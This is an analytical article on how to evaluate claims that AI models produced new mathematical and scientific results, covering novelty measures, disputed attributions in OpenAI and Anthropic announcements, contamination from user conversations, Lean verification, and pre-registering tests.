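The researchers suggest that motivation and methodology could serve as features of scientific work, but they tested the measure only on stories. It would need major changes to serve as a prior-art search. It compared responses against 3,404 stories by 21 language models, or about 68 per prompt, so it measures how unusual a response is among models' responses. A response recited from an obscure paper could score very high if no other model reproduces that paper.

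To check a claim of novelty against prior art, an evaluator also needs the distance to the closest match rather than the average distance. Suppose a proof is identical to one of 68 reference proofs and completely unlike the other 67. Its average score would be 67/68, or about 0.99, even though the one match shows that the proof isn't new. The measure deliberately leaves out quality, so a false proof can score as well as a correct one. The researchers had to remove incoherent stories, which can look highly original.

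### Erdős problems that were already solved

Evaluators outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot search the full training data of those companies' models, so they have to rely on the published literature and on what the companies disclose. They should first check that the result itself is new.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site means he personally doesn't know of a solution. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

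Neither the ideas nor the results were new, and a list of open problems was a poor reference set. But GPT-5 found papers that a specialist had missed, so evaluators could use such a model to search for each idea in a claimed new method. They would need to check the references it returns, since systems in the First Proof tests sometimes cited theorems that don't exist.

### The ten results of August 2026

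On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each result as solving or substantially advancing a long-standing open problem. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The announcement originally claimed that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

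Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians soon challenged that claim for two of the most prominent results. One result improved the best limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very high dimension. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the manuscript presented the argument as its own. Miller called the omission systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

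An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". OpenAI reworded the announcement and planned small updates to the paper.

The charge of misconduct and the question of novelty need separate answers. The improved limit is new regardless of who devised the argument, and the citation would still be missing even if Astra had reinvented the argument independently. OpenAI could check whether Astra recalled the argument by running a cold-recall probe, in which the same version of the model is given only the title of the 2016 paper and asked for the main steps.

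The other disputed result concerns groups, which are sets of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine. A group is "sofic" if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a group without this property, and Astra constructed one. Scientific American traced the key step to ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where one of the two papers' authors works, separates the old parts from the new:

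- Gábor Kun had proved that, for groups of a certain kind, a finite approximation breaks up into well-connected pieces after a negligible change.
- Kun and Andreas Thom had proved that an approximation consisting of a single such piece imposes strong conditions on certain related groups.
- Astra's proof adds a way to match the separate pieces and extract one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. It then chooses a group that violates the conditions, which gives a contradiction.

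The institute says that the manuscript names both earlier theorems as its main inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blames the company's publicity for the exaggeration. Thom, whose work the proof uses, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The matching step is a better candidate for a new method than anything in the sphere-packing dispute, but only if the model found it unaided.

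### Ideas supplied by users

Before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on the matching problem and on extensions of his work with Kun. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. An OpenAI researcher replied that this had not happened. Thom considers the answer unjustifiably broad because he thinks it covers only direct access, though he doesn't claim to have proof that the conversations were used. In June he had turned off the setting that allows OpenAI to train on his conversations, but it is unclear what happened to earlier ones.

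A literature search cannot detect contamination from users' conversations with a model. A researcher might describe an unpublished idea to a chatbot, the developer might train on the conversation, and a later model might then produce the idea. Removing names protects the researcher's privacy but does not remove the mathematics. Even a conversation that contains no solution may help a later model by showing which approach an expert considers promising. Thom was surprised that Astra had used his approach, because most researchers favoured a different one.

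A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement in September that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. However, Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

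In the third case, from biology, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery and says Anthropic's scientists gave only "high-level direction". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short repeating sequences next to two genes. People then carried out the laboratory experiments.

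Earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claims priority only for the wider arrangement, including the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. If that claim is correct, the finding is new, but it came from the existing method of screening a database for unusual neighbours of known genes.

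The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also casts doubt on the finding. A University of Copenhagen researcher said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and the announced discovery matched their work. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so more than one group could evidently make findings in this area from public data. Independent discovery by Claude is plausible, but so is the Copenhagen researcher's concern, and a match between two findings isn't enough to show which is correct.

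Developers could investigate such claims by searching stored conversations for the critical idea and letting an independent auditor check the search. They could also give the problem to a version of the model whose training ended before the conversations. If that version finds the same solution, the conversations weren't necessary for finding it, though a failure might only mean that the earlier model is weaker.

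### New ideas and new combinations

In February 2026, Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a genuinely new idea from a language model. The unit-distance proof came three months later. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who examined it, concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Fournier-Facio was at first stunned by the non-sofic group, but found it less novel after reading the proof as he would read a human's.

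The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea. None of these proofs introduced a concept comparable to Boden's transformational examples, such as the ring structure of benzene, so Hairer's remark still holds if he meant ideas of that kind. If an unexpected choice among known tools can also count as a new idea, the growing degree in the unit-distance proof is a plausible example, because experts had good reasons to dismiss that choice and it turned out to be right.

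### What a machine-checked proof establishes

OpenAI released its ten results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If the check succeeds, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms. But Lean checks only whether the steps are valid, so a proof copied from a textbook passes just as an original one would. The file shows which theorems from Lean's library the proof uses, which gives evaluators a place to start looking for earlier work, but the library covers only part of mathematics.

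It is still worth checking first that a method works, since one that doesn't needs no literature search. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many of them without Lean proofs. A day later it withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised another 14, in one case to correct an outdated citation.

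Evaluators also need to confirm that the Lean proof and the written proof are the same. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that they differ for the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. An evaluator who traces the ideas in the written proof may therefore be studying a different method from the one the computer verified.

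### Withheld proofs and logs

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, outsiders can't list its ideas or search for them in earlier work. The claim of a new result may be correct, but nothing yet supports a claim of a new method.

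Evaluators also need the prompts and the record of the run, not just the published proof. Even a short instruction such as "Look for a counterexample" could have saved the unit-distance model much of its search. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not say which prompts it had used. OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland regards such claims as unverified until other people can use the model to replicate the results.

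Failed attempts are part of the record too. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve before it announced the ten results. For the October release, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. The released manuscripts cover 372 problems, or roughly 9% of those attempted.

With so many attempts, even a small leak can account for a noticeable share of the successes. Suppose the key ideas for 40 of 4,000 problems had reached the model through conversations or little-known papers, and the model solved all 40 of those and 8% of the rest. It would solve about 357 problems, and about 11% of these apparent breakthroughs would come from a leak that affected 1% of the problems. The most surprising results may be the most likely to come from the leak, since an idea from an expert's unpublished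 work can look like a major advance by the model.

### Registering the test in advance

In September 2026, an independent group of mathematicians recommended that companies release AI results promptly through academic channels and disclose the model, the prompts and the computing costs. These recommendations apply once a result exists. By then, the company has a reason to describe it favourably, and people may have forgotten who suggested what. A prospective test fixes these details before anyone knows the outcome, as registering a medical trial does.

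| Fixed before the run | What the developer records | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Every problem to be attempted, what would count as a solution, and what experts already know about it | Was the problem open, and how many attempts failed? |
| The available information | The exact version of the model, when its training data ended, whether they include users' conversations, and which tools and sources it can use | Could the model have seen the 2016 argument, Thom's conversations or the Copenhagen group's work? |
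| The human contributions | The prompts, the surrounding software, and who may intervene and how | What did "high-level direction" consist of? |

The record of human contributions should include why people chose the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it started using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Knowing that a problem is within reach is a useful hint, even if the prompt never mentions it.

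A company that doesn't want competitors to know which problems it is attempting can publish a cryptographic hash of its plan. This is a short code that reveals nothing about a long enough document but changes if anyone alters a single character. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can check that it matches the code.

Experts should also write down, before the run, which approaches they would consider routine. First Proof's contributors did something similar by describing the novelty and difficulty of their own proofs in advance. Without such a statement, referees can too easily call a solution obvious once they have seen it, or original because they don't know the relevant field. The referees should include specialists from the fields whose tools the solution uses. For example, the unit-distance proof drew mostly on sources in number theory.

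The developer should release the model's first complete answer as well as the polished paper. People used another AI tool to improve the presentation of the unit-distance proof, and people also helped prepare the manuscripts for the ten August results. Such editing can add citations that the model never gave, or remove traces of where an idea came from. King argues that AI systems for science need complete provenance, a full record of how they reached each result.

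Even a careful developer can't list everything a model absorbed during pretraining, so evaluators still need recall probes and a literature search even with registration. Developers also can't register an unplanned discovery, such as one that turns up in a routine evaluation. In those cases, the developer can keep a dated log of every run, including failures, and have an outside body store it so that nobody can select or rewrite entries later.
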